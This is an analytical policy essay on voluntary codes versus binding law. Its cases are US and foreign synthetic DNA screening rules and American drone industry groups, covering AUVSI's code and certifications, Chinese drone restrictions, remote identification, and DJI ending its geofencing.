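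President Biden ordered a national funding condition in October 2023, and the White House published the details in 2024. The first stage covered sequences of at least 200 letters and was due to start on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A second stage, due in October 2026, would have lowered the threshold to 50 letters and covered some dangerous sequences from unregulated organisms. Suppliers only had to attest that they complied. Federal agencies were supposed to develop ways of testing suppliers but had not produced any when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

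Nine days after the first stage was due to start, Trump signed an order to replace the framework within 90 days. The order also called for stronger enforcement and a plan to cover research without federal funding, which accounts for about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who did not know which rules applied to them.

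The White House finally issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security group, sets out its main requirements:

- Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
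- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years.

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, the period that the consortium chose in 2009. The biggest change is that NIST will keep testing both the software and the suppliers, whereas the consortium tested a company only when it joined.

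The policy will not take full effect until October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reported that Esvelt and other scientists welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps. Esvelt thought the 50-letter threshold still left room for abuse. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, noted that the rules for benchtop machines did not cover those already in use. In 2010 Gronvall had argued against rules stricter than the voluntary guidance, but by 2021 she had testified for a Maryland bill that would have made certification compulsory.

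Other governments have reached different stages:

| Measure | Who has to comply | Who checks | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US funding policy | Federally funded researchers and the suppliers they use | NIST | Taking effect in stages |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers to the US market | Commerce Department rules, with audits | Not passed |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | No enforcement | Published |
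| Proposed EU Biotech Act | All suppliers in the EU | Member states, through audits | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The EU proposal has the largest penalties, up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Senate bill would allow civil penalties of up to $750,000 for an organisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026, and the House also has a bipartisan bill. New Zealand also proposed compulsory screening, but the bill stalled over unrelated provisions on genetic modification.

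A US law could also affect foreign suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy around 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Many foreign companies would therefore have to comply to keep their American customers.

### Why companies might want a law

Several DNA manufacturers have asked for a law requiring them to screen orders. Twist and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed screening bills, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American synthesis companies support legislation covering the whole US market. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record keeping (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the groups that signed). The AI companies had little to lose,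 since DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for the screening.

The consortium's position is less clear. Mehta and Hopkins write that the industry broadly supports making screening a legal requirement, but they warn, citing confidential conversations with the consortium's leaders, that the details matter. They do not list BIO, the biotechnology association that fought visits under the biological weapons protocol, among the supporters. BIO's members mostly buy DNA rather than sell it, so it has less to gain from rules that bind rival suppliers.

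The Maryland Tech Council, which represents technology and life sciences companies in that state, openly opposed a compulsory scheme. It testified against the 2021 bill that Gronvall supported, which would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. The council argued that screening needed federal regulation rather than "a patchwork of state laws", and the sponsors withdrew the bill before a vote. The argument was reasonable because the industry sells across state lines, but there was no federal law to take the bill's place, and there still isn't one more than five years later.

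The manufacturers' interest in a law comes from the cost of screening. Diggans and Leproust explain that this cost stays roughly fixed while the price of DNA falls, partly because interpreting the computer's results generally takes someone with a doctorate. Suppose screening costs $5 per order. If the average order sells for $200, screening is 2.5 per cent of the price. If competition pushes the price down to $50, it is 10 per cent, and a rival that doesn't screen can charge 10 per cent less for the same DNA.

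Companies that do not screen orders have a price advantage over those that do, and this free-rider problem gets worse as the technology improves. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove that advantage. It could also protect companies in court, because they could show that they had met a recognised standard.

Twist's requests changed as the field developed. In 2019 Diggans and Leproust mainly asked the government for broader guidance, research funding and a shared public database of dangerous sequences, all of which would have made voluntary screening cheaper. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science have since provided some of that help by offering free screening software. A small supplier now has less excuse for not screening, although it still has to pay people to follow up on flagged orders.

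Large companies could also use a law to keep small competitors out, since they can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. To reduce this risk, Mehta and Hopkins suggest public technical standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a new supplier would not have to build its own system. The risk is a good reason to keep compliance cheap, but a weaker reason to exempt small suppliers, because an attacker would look for the companies that the law left out.

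## The unmanned-systems association AUVSI, its code and its lobbying

Drone makers, like DNA suppliers, sell a useful product to customers who may misuse it. Their main American trade association is AUVSI, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, founded in 1972. In 2012, when the "U" still stood for "Unmanned", it published a short code of conduct that nobody enforced. It later set up certification schemes with real checks, and it has campaigned to restrict Chinese drones in the American market.

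### Members and the 2012 aviation law

In 2012 AUVSI claimed more than 7,000 members from 2,100 organisations. sUAS News' *Drone industry's Code of Conduct disappoints* lists the military contractors Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon and BAE Systems among them. The civilian market was still tiny. Flying a drone in American airspace generally required a permit from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and only about 300 were in force, according to AP's *Conduct code for unmanned aircraft is unveiled* (2012).

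In February 2012 Congress told the FAA to open the airspace to drones by 30 September 2015. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2012) lists several earlier deadlines, including six test sites within six months and access for drones under 55 pounds within 27 months.

*Baby Steps*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says AUVSI at first took credit for writing the exact language in the FAA bill, and also mentions $2.3 million of lobbying. AUVSI was probably not the only author. *Turner Includes Language for UAS Vehicles in Final FAA Bill* (2012), from Congressman Mike Turner's office, credits him with the language on test sites, and AP reported that the Defense Department had also pressed Congress to act.

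The FAA missed the 2015 deadline. In AUVSI's testimony to Congress that month, Brian Wynne complained that businesses still had to apply for individual exemptions, of which the agency had granted more than 1,400 (*Prepared Statement of Brian Wynne*, 2015). AUVSI also led 28 other organisations and companies in a letter of protest (*AUVSI and 28 Organizations Mark Missed FAA Deadline for UAS Integration*, The American Surveyor, 2015).

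Drone companies wanted regulation for a different reason from chemical companies. A chemical plant can usually operate unless a rule stops it, but a commercial drone could not legally fly until the FAA allowed it. Drone companies therefore wanted rules quickly, though not necessarily strict ones. Their lobbying probably did little harm to safety, because the law set deadlines and left most safety standards to the FAA. Privacy was a bigger gap in the law, and soon caused the industry trouble.

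### What the code committed members to

The 2012 law alarmed people across the political spectrum, who feared that police and businesses would watch them from the air. Legislators began to propose restrictions, and AUVSI published its code that July. Paul McDuffee, who helped draft the code and worked for a Boeing subsidiary that made drones, told AP, "We understand as an industry that we've got a public relations problem."

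AUVSI's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations Industry "Code of Conduct"* contains 12 promises under three headings:

- **Safety.** Members will not fly in a way that creates "undue risk", will use trained and competent pilots, and will assess the risks before each flight. The assessment has to cover weather, likely equipment failures, the crew's fitness, the airspace, radio frequencies and the aircraft's reliability.
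- **Professionalism.** Members will obey the law, act as responsible members of the aviation community, respond to the public's needs and cooperate with the authorities, including in accident investigations. They will also plan for emergencies and share the plans with the authorities.
- **Respect.** Members will respect other users of the airspace, people's privacy and the public's concerns, and will support public education about drones.

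An outsider could check a few of these promises, such as those to assess risks in advance and to share emergency plans. Most of the others are too vague to check. The code doesn't define undue risk or a competent pilot, and it covers privacy in one seven-word sentence. It sets no limits on what operators may film, how long they may keep the footage or who may see it.

The code also has no penalties, no audits and no duty to report accidents. It does not mention weapons, although a Texas sheriff's office had already bought a $300,000 drone and its chief deputy had told reporters that the office might one day fit it with tear gas or rubber bullets. The code would not clearly have prohibited that.

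### The critics, and the case for a short code

A Brookings commentary observed that a golfer who breaks a country club's rules risks a harsher punishment than a drone company that breaks this code. It added that companies' promise to obey the law adds nothing, since they must obey it anyway. It also found no plan for keeping drones away from dangerous customers or dealing with hackers, although a university team in Texas had recently hacked a drone's navigation system.

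Privacy groups wanted binding rules. *Industry Association Publishes Guidelines for Drone Operators*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, called the code "voluntary and not enforceable". EPIC had petitioned the FAA that February for privacy regulations, with the support of more than 100 organisations, experts and members of the public. Chris Calabrese, a lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), credited the association with paying attention to privacy but said that Congress needed to step in.

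There is a reasonable case for starting with a short code. In 2012 the industry had almost no civilian flying experience on which to base detailed standards, and a long code might have taken years to negotiate. Even Brookings thought it sensible for a trade group to avoid the hardest questions at first, and called the code a positive step. A few years earlier, 60 per cent of the association's key stakeholders had said in a survey that drones would raise no social, ethical or moral problems.

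The Canadian chemical association also began with a nonbinding, one-page statement of intentions, which it made a condition of membership five years later. A weak first code is therefore a much better sign if the association later strengthens it.

### What followed

The 2012 code did not set up a register of adopters or a complaints procedure, so it produced no figures on how many firms followed it. It also did not state any grounds on which AUVSI could expel a member.

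In 2015 President Obama told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to bring companies and privacy advocates together to write best practices for drone privacy. The resulting guidance, which AUVSI supported, came out in May 2016. It advised operators to tell people about planned filming where practicable and to avoid keeping personal data longer than reasonably necessary. It filled some of the gaps in the 2012 code, but it was also voluntary, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

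AUVSI then moved from promises to certification. In late 2017 it announced the Trusted Operator programme for pilots and training organisations, and in February 2023 it launched Green UAS, a security check for drones.

| | 2012 code | Trusted Operator | Green UAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | Designers, testers and operators | Pilots and training organisations | Drone models and their makers |
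| What it checks | Nothing | Knowledge, flying skill and safety practices | Cybersecurity, remote connections and the origin of components |
| Who checks | Nobody | Training providers that AUVSI accredits | AUVSI, with help from specialist firms |

Trusted Operator has three levels. Vision Systems Design's *Unmanned systems* (2018) explains that the second suits flights near expensive structures such as power lines, and the third suits places such as chemical plants and mines, where an accident could be very dangerous. Pilots must demonstrate their flying skill at the top level. NC State University, which is accredited to deliver all three levels, presents the scheme as filling a gap left by the FAA's fairly minimal rules.

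This is a large improvement on an undefined promise to use competent pilots. But the organisations that train the pilots also deliver the certification, which gives them some reason not to fail paying customers, though AUVSI's accreditation of the providers may limit this problem. The scheme is also voluntary, so it is likely to attract careful pilots more than reckless ones.

Green UAS is modelled on Blue UAS, the Defense Department's list of drones it considers secure enough to buy. HSToday's *AUVSI Launches Cybersecurity Certification Program for Commercial Drones* reports that assessors examine the device's security and the manufacturer's own cyber practices. They also check compliance with federal limits on components from China and some other countries. Fortress Information Security provides the programme's supply-chain expertise, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2023). The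 check is useful to buyers because the alternative label, "NDAA-compliant", is not centrally audited, as Unmanned Aerial Online's *Blue UAS, Green UAS and NDAA-Compliant* (2026) notes.

The Defense Department has since recognised AUVSI as an assessor for the Blue list, and a Green UAS certificate now satisfies the Blue requirements, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*. AUVSI describes itself as a "neutral industry trade association", but it assesses products that its members sell, or that compete with theirs. That doesn't show any assessment was biased. The Defense Department has a reason to notice if AUVSI approves insecure drones, which is more oversight than most association schemes receive.

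### The campaign against Chinese drones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, used to have a representative on AUVSI's board. In September 2023 AUVSI launched the Partnership for Drone Competitiveness to reduce Chinese influence in the market. Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Launches Partnership for Drone Competitiveness* lists the American manufacturers Skydio, BRINC and AeroVironment among its supporters.

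*Testimony of Michael Robbins* (Robbins, 2026) sets out the security argument against Chinese drones. Robbins, then AUVSI's president, told Congress that Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services and forbids them to disclose that help. A drone carries cameras and other sensors, and someone who took control of it could crash it. Federally funded researchers found that DJI made 96 per cent of the drones they detected in American airspace through late 2025, so any weakness in DJI's drones would affect almost the whole civilian fleet. Robbins also cited a 2024 warning from the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency that Chinese drones pose significant risks to critical infrastructure.

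This evidence shows only that China could misuse the drones. Robbins's account of the drone market includes no case of the Chinese government spying or causing damage through a DJI drone in the United States. This is only limited reassurance, because a company that helped Chinese intelligence would have to keep it secret. DJI says its products have passed years of security reviews.

The association's members also have a commercial interest in the restrictions. Robbins complained that Chinese subsidies let DJI sell below cost. That may well be true, but it is a complaint about trade, not security. Covering Companies (2025), a journalism project at the City University of New York, concluded that American manufacturers stood to gain most from a DJI ban and reported that Skydio had spent $670,000 on lobbying that year. AUVSI (2026) reported $150,000 in lobbying expenses in a single disclosure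 that April.

Drone users have objected mainly to the cost. Robbins (2024) told Congress that about 90 per cent of public safety agencies with drones still used at least some Chinese ones. One first-responder group argued in a reply published by sUAS News (*AUVSI President's Op-Ed Article in Drone Life on February 24, 2025*, 2025) that its agencies should be free to choose drones based on capability, price and mission.

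The Drone Service Providers Alliance, which represents commercial operators, wants the government to test what each drone does with its data, wherever it comes from. DroneXL (2026) supports this position with an example from San Francisco, where someone in the police department created a link to live video from five American-made drones and set no access code. The feeds were open to anyone online for about six months before security researchers found them. Skydio's chief executive admitted the company had made such a link "much too easy" to create.

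Critics also accuse AUVSI of lobbying privately for stricter measures than it supports publicly. In early 2024 Robbins said that AUVSI did not support an immediate ban on Chinese drones. DroneXL (2026) says that AUVSI was privately backing immediate bans in Utah and Florida, and that the site has published AUVSI's lobbying letters from Utah. The Florida charge is harder to accept, because Robbins testified that AUVSI had "resolutely opposed" that state's ban. DroneXL is also not a neutral source. Its article *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026) discloses that the site is a partner of the Drone Advocacy Alliance, which DJI sponsors.

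### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

Congress had first restricted the government's own purchases of Chinese drones. A law passed in December 2024 gave security agencies a year to review DJI and another Chinese manufacturer, Autel. If the agencies found a risk or missed the deadline, the companies would go on the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). New models on the list cannot get the FCC authorisation that radio equipment needs before it can be sold.

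On 22 December 2025 the FCC went much further and listed essentially all new foreign-made drones and critical components, including those from allies. The Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security can clear particular products, according to *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Already authorised models could stay on sale, and owners could keep flying them.

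AUVSI praised the FCC's decision but asked for a transparent waiver system for products from friendly countries (DroneDJ, *AUVSI cheers FCC move as US closes door on new foreign drones*). The Commercial Drone Alliance, another industry group, considered the rule too broad (McNabb, 2026, *Industry Group Sounds Alarm on FCC's Broad Foreign Drone Rule*). Later exceptions eased some of the industry's alarm, according to Commercial UAV News (2026).

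In July 2026 the FCC made two proposals to stop imports and sales of some models it had already authorised. One covered equipment from nine companies, and the other covered foreign drones that the agency called "military-grade". That category included any drone that had a thermal camera or a laser-based distance sensor, or that weighed 55 pounds or more. Fire and rescue services use thermal cameras to find missing people.

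The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, supported the second proposal, arguing that heavy payloads, long flight times and advanced sensors make these drones valuable for directing fire and dropping weapons (FDD, 2026). Almost everyone else who responded was opposed. Pilot Institute, a training company, read 3,824 public comments and classed 3,770 as opposed and 16 as supportive, according to DroneXL (2026). The company opposed the plan, and people with something to lose are more likely to comment, so these figures don't measure public opinion. The comments do contain useful evidence about cost, such as a dealer's price quotes showing that a Skydio model cost two to four times as much as the foreign thermal drones it would replace.

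Only one of the 16 supporters was a trade association, and it represented American makers and users of agricultural drones. AUVSI therefore either did not take part or did not endorse the plan as written. *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026) still described the rule as a proposal on 1 December.

### Whether security and market aims can be told apart

Protecting American drone makers from competition and protecting national security sometimes call for different policies, and AUVSI's choices in those cases are better evidence of its motives than its statements. A drone from an American ally competes with American products but poses little risk of Chinese espionage. AUVSI asked the government to exempt allies, which suggests that security mattered to it. However, some of its members depend on allied suppliers, so it also had a commercial reason to ask.

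Robbins then defended the broader restriction anyway. According to DroneXL's *AUVSI's Robbins Defends Broader-Than-Asked FCC Drone Ban* (2026), Robbins told AUVSI's conference in May that the White House wanted more manufacturing in the United States, and called this industrial aim "a goal we can all get behind". By July Robbins was again telling Congress that restrictions work best when they focus on foreign adversaries.

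An association concerned only with security would presumably want a compulsory cybersecurity standard for every manufacturer, since American drones can be insecure too. AUVSI has created a cybersecurity standard, Green UAS, but it is voluntary, while the restrictions on foreign drones are law. The operators' alliance is right that a test would find weaknesses that a rule about origin misses. But AUVSI has a good argument that tests are not enough. A test shows where a drone sends its data at the time, and the Chinese government could later order a software update that changes this. Together, the two arguments support testing all drones and adding restrictions on Chinese ones where the data is sensitive.

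AUVSI also argues that dependence on Chinese suppliers is dangerous in itself, because China could cut off drones or components in a crisis. If so, the commercial success of American manufacturers is part of national security, and commercial motives can't be separated from security ones. A particular restriction can still be judged by whether it reduces the danger enough to justify its cost. The December 2025 listing probably reduces the espionage risk slowly, since existing drones can keep flying. Its effect on American production will also take time to appear, and much of the cost will come when operators have to replace their fleets.

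Restrictions on foreign drones do much less to prevent misuse by the operator. FCC (2025) cited criminals and terrorists among its reasons for the listing, but they can also use American drones. AUVSI addressed that danger more directly when it supported the SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025, which lets trained state and local police detect and stop threatening drones.

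## Drone groups on pilot rules, remote identification and airspace incidents

AUVSI, with its code of conduct and its campaign on Chinese drones, is one of several American drone groups, and they often wanted opposite rules for pilots. The Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), which represents hobbyists, did not want the FAA to regulate its members. The Commercial Drone Alliance and the Small UAV Coalition, which represent commercial drone companies, came to want federal rules to cover hobbyists too. DJI, the Chinese manufacturer, sold drones to both hobbyists and companies.

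### The hobby exemption

Model aircraft clubs had governed themselves for decades under the AMA's safety code, and the 2012 aviation law protected that arrangement. Under section 336, the FAA could not "promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", as the law firm Kelley Drye explains in *That Won't Fly*. To qualify, hobbyists had to fly purely for recreation, keep the aircraft in sight, give way to crewed aircraft and notify any airport within five miles. They also had to follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide "community-based organization", which in practice usually meant the AMA. The FAA could still penalise anyone who endangered other aircraft, as the Heritage Foundation's *Federal Drone Registry Declared Unlawful* notes.

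This deal made sense for club members flying from a known field. But within a few years, shops were selling ready-to-fly camera drones to people who had never heard of the AMA. By the end of 2017, more than 873,000 hobbyist owners had registwith the FAA, while the AMA had about 200,000 members, less than a quarter as many. Owners outside the AMA could qualify for the exemption only by following a suitable code, and nobody checked whether they did.

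### Know Before You Fly and the count of near misses

In December 2014 the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International and the Small UAV Coalition started Know Before You Fly, a campaign to teach new drone owners where they could fly. The AMA (2015) reported that by September 2015 six manufacturers and distributors, including DJI, had agreed to put the campaign's brochures in their packaging, and a chain of 18 hobby shops was displaying its materials. These figures measure how widely the campaign spread its advice, not whether it made flying safer.

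As pilots reported more drones near aircraft, the FAA announced in August 2015 that "close calls" had soared, citing more than 650 reports. It then released 764 records. The AMA read them all and found explicit mention of a near miss or near collision in only 27, and of a pilot taking evasive action in only 10. One pilot had reported an object that "resembled a dog", and some of the most serious incidents involved military drones.

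Researchers at Bard College's drone research centre counted very differently. The table combines the AMA's figures with those from Robohub's *New report offers comprehensive study of the risks drones pose to aircraft* and Holland Michel and Gettinger's *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports* (2016).

| Who counted | Period | Incidents | Near misses or close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | November 2014 to August 2015 | 764 | 27 (3.5%) |
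| Bard College | December 2013 to September 2015 | 921 | 327 (36%) |
| Bard College | August 2015 to January 2016 | 519 | 188 (36%) |

The tenfold gap comes mostly from definitions. The AMA counted a report only if someone had explicitly called the incident a near miss, so a drone reported 50 feet from a wing might not count. The Bard study also counted any drone reported within 500 feet of an aircraft. That threshold was reasonable because an airliner on approach covers 500 feet in about two seconds, but a pilot who glimpses a small object at that speed can easily misjudge its distance. The AMA's figure is therefore probably too low, and Bard's depends on distance estimates that nobody could verify.

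The AMA had good reason to dispute the FAA's headline, because the agency admitted that it had no regulatory definition of a close call and later called the same reports "possible encounters". The AMA also acknowledged the danger, asking for better classification of the reports and more fines for reckless flying.

The Academy of Model Aeronautics' next analysis, *An Analysis of the FAA's March 2016 UAS Sightings* (2016), was less convincing. It concluded that sightings appeared to be declining while sales rose sharply. Monthly reports did fall that winter, but they had also fallen the winter before. Holland Michel and Gettinger found that incidents had roughly tripled compared with the same months a year earlier, from 169 to 519. Growing public attention may have produced some of the extra reports, but the figures gave no good reason to think the problem was shrinking.

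The AMA also objected, correctly, that the FAA was blaming hobbyists for flights whose operators nobody had identified. This was a good argument for identifying the operators, but the AMA resisted the first attempt to do so, at least for its own members.

### The court ruling and the end of the exemption

In December 2015 the FAA began requiring owners of drones between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register for $5 and mark their drones with a registration number. Owners who failed to register faced up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*. The Academy of Model Aeronautics thought registration needlessly duplicated its own membership system. The Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International and the drone maker DJI supported registration because it made owners accountable.

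John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, sued, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration rule as it applied to model aircraft. The FAA had argued that registration served the law's purpose of improving aviation safety. The court held that registration was a new rule about model aircraft, and section 336 forbade such rules. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress could repeal the ban, but he took no position on whether it should.

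Congress restored registration that December, after a gap of about seven months, but left the rest of the exemption in place. The Commercial Drone Alliance's *Hobbyist and Model Aircraft Should be Regulated by the FAA* (2018) called for full repeal. The Alliance accepted that model flyers had a good record but said "hobbyists are no longer flying alone". It argued that many owners wrongly believed they qualified for the exemption, and that the FAA could not manage mixed traffic if it could regulate only part of it. DroneDJ reported that Amazon, though not a member, wanted the same change before it began drone deliveries.

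The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *AMA Response to Commercial Drone Alliance* objected to "for-profit companies" writing the rules for a hobby with an 80-year safety record. It warned that the FAA was already short of staff and that the AMA was doing part of the agency's job. The AMA was willing to accept "some tweaks" to clarify who was exempt, and remote identification for heavier or more capable drones.

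Companies stood to benefit from repeal because it would make it easier to expand commercial flights and would place few new burdens on their own pilots, who already had to follow federal rules. Their argument was still the stronger one, because the AMA could train and discipline its members but had no authority over the other three-quarters of registered owners.

Congress repealed section 336 in October 2018. The Small UAV Coalition (2018) had praised the agreement on the wider bill the month before. Hobbyists must now pass a free safety test, get permission to fly in controlled airspace near airports and stay below 400 feet elsewhere. They still follow a community organisation's guidelines, but the organisation must develop them in coordination with the FAA. The AMA therefore kept its role, but its members lost their immunity from new rules.

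### How remote identification works

Police often struggle to find the person flying a drone, who may be standing out of sight on a roof or in a car park. Remote identification, which the FAA calls a "digital license plate", is meant to solve this. It works as follows:

1. The drone continuously sends out a radio signal, using Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, with an identification number and its position, height and speed.
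2. A drone with built-in equipment also sends the position of the pilot's controls. An older drone with an add-on module sends its take-off point instead.
3. Anyone close enough can read the signal with a suitable phone or receiver.
4. The signal does not include the owner's name. Only the FAA and people it authorises can match the number to the registration database.

Hobbyists can fly without remote identification equipment at sites the FAA has approved for the purpose. GAO's *Drones* (2024) explains that only recognised community organisations and educational institutions can apply for these sites. Drones of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are exempt if their owners fly them only for recreation.

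### Eight years from law to enforcement

Work on remote identification began in July 2016, when Congress, responding to concerns from police and security agencies, told the FAA to convene industry to develop standards (*FAA Releases Remote ID ARC Report and Recommendations* (2017)). The resulting advisory committee of more than 70 members met in 2017 and disagreed most about whether the rules should cover hobbyists. Its report proposed excluding model aircraft, but fewer than half of the voting members supported this, according to Hogan Lovells (2017), a law firm whose partner Lisa Ellman also helped to run the Commercial Drone Alliance. The Academy of Model Aeronautics wanted the exclusion for aircraft flown under its code. The Alliance wanted hobbyists covered because police cannot tell from the ground why someone is flying a drone.

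In March 2017, DJI proposed that drones broadcast identifying information that people nearby could read, and opposed a system that would send data on every flight to an internet database. DJI considered a local broadcast enough for police and better for pilots' privacy. It was also convenient for DJI, which could add the broadcast to many existing drones through a software update and began selling a receiver for it that October.

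In December 2019 the FAA proposed that most drones should transmit identification both by broadcast and over the internet. DJI commissioned a study that put the cost at about nine times the FAA's estimate. Hobbyists objected to paying for a data connection and to a one-year deadline for nominating exempt flying sites. Companies planning deliveries were more supportive of the internet connection, because a traffic system has to track drones many miles away.

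The final rule of January 2021 dropped the internet requirement, and the FAA acknowledged that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties. The rule also dropped the one-year deadline for flying sites. Pilots had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA did not fully enforce the rule until March 2024 (Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*).

That was seven years and eight months after Congress acted. The hobby exemption probably accounts for some of the delay, since the FAA could not impose the equipment on qualifying hobbyists while section 336 was in force. But Congress repealed that section after 27 months, and it took more than five years after that to draft and redesign the rule and give manufacturers time to build the equipment. The AMA's doubts about near misses helped it defend the exemption, so they may have contributed to the delay before the repeal, but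 they can't explain most of the total.

### What compliance looks like now

Researchers have tested remote identification with ground receivers. DroneLife (2025) reported that in one such study, barely half of registered commercial drones and about a third of recreational ones were broadcasting. The receivers worked reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), which the FAA funded, also found that most flights were short, so police have little time to get within range and find the pilot.

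The law enforcement agencies that GAO contacted for its 2024 report knew little about remote identification or how to use it, and organisations representing them had received no guidance on it from the FAA. The FAA has since built a tool for looking up registrations and demonstrated it to police at a conference in March 2026. The Department of Homeland Security expected to finish its own app for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists its related recommendation as open.

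Remote identification has already been useful for research. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, which summarises work up to December 2025, found that most drones fly low, slowly and close to their operators, although a significant share exceeded the local height limits around airports. This is better evidence than pilots' brief sightings, and it partly supports the hobbyists' view that most flying is harmless. However, it reveals little about drones that do not broadcast, which may well include the most troublesome ones.

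### Gatwick

On the evening of 19 December 2018, people at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, reported drones near the runway. The runway stayed closed until 21 December, apart from a brief reopening, which disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police arrested a local couple who were not involved and later paid them £200,000. The police never found a drone or an operator. One senior detective said there might not have been a drone, but the force soon backed away from this and pointed to its many credible witnesses.

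Drone enthusiasts spent years requesting official records to show that the sightings were false. Their doubts were reasonable, as nobody had produced a verified photograph. Even if every sighting was wrong, the airport would have needed a way to detect drones, because without one it could not tell a false alarm from a real danger. Remote identification would have helped only a little. It could have ruled out drones that were broadcasting, but someone who intends to close an airport can switch the signal off.

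The industry mostly responded as if the threat was real. In February 2019 DJI announced more detailed flight-zone maps for European airports. AUVSI and the association of North American airports set up a task force, led by former FAA head Michael Huerta, that urged the government to move faster on remote identification. The shutdown gave companies a strong reason to act, because another one could have led governments to restrict all drones.

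### The Los Angeles collision and DJI's flight-zone blocks

On 9 January 2025 a DJI drone hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, despite a temporary ban on drones in the area. The collision damaged the aircraft's wing and grounded it for several days. The drone's pilot, who later pleaded guilty, had flown it more than a mile and lost sight of it. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) noted that the model weighed less than 250 grams and may not have been broadcasting its identity, so the FBI had to look for the pilot by other means.

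Four days later, on 13 January, DJI stopped using geofencing to block drones from most of the areas it had restricted in the United States. Pilots instead received warnings, based on FAA maps, which they could dismiss. Geofencing compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted areas and prevents the drone from entering them. DJI had introduced this safeguard around airports in 2013 and later extended it. Fortune (2015) describes an early version.

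DJI (2025) said that ending its no-fly zones followed a similar change in Europe the year before and fitted the aims of remote identification. It described the move as "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", according to PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025). An FAA spokesperson confirmed that the agency did not require geofencing. A drawback of the old system was that pilots with official permission to fly in a restricted area still had to ask DJI to unlock the drone.

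Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision and warned about its effect on pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. ASSURE's researchers also expected more flights into protected airspace. DJI's argument that remote identification could replace blocks was weakest for the lightest drones, because their owners can turn the signal off. Remote identification can help police find a pilot, but usually only after the drone has entered the restricted area, which a block is meant to prevent.

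The collision is weak evidence about the new policy, because it happened while the blocks were still in place. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* cites an explanation from DroneXL that blocks for temporary restrictions, such as those over a fire, depended on the drone's internet connection. Permanent blocks around airports relied less on that connection. They were probably most useful against careless or ignorant pilots, who are presumably far more common than malicious ones, but no one has published a comparison of how often pilots entered restricted areas before and after the change.

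DJI, like DuPont in chemicals, had such a large stake in its industry's reputation that it made sense to pay for geofencing without waiting for its rivals. By 2025 it faced a possible American ban whatever it did, which may have made a good reputation there less valuable, but this would not explain why it withdrew geofencing in Europe first. Neither federal law nor AUVSI's code required geofencing, so DJI could use an app update to withdraw its most direct protection against stray flights.

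### Long-range flight and counter-drone powers

The most important rule for commercial operators is still the one on flights beyond the pilot's sight. Until it takes effect, a company that wants to deliver parcels or inspect long pipelines generally needs special permission from the FAA. The Commercial Drone Alliance and AUVSI welcomed the general rule that the FAA proposed in August 2025. Groups representing pilots of small planes objected to a provision that would give drones priority over some aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The FAA reopened the proposal for comments in February 2026, and in May it told GAO that it had not yet issued the final rule.

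This rule matters to hobbyists because delivery drones will use the same low airspace. In 2018, the AMA said that it supported commercial flights but that no group had a greater claim to the airspace than any other.

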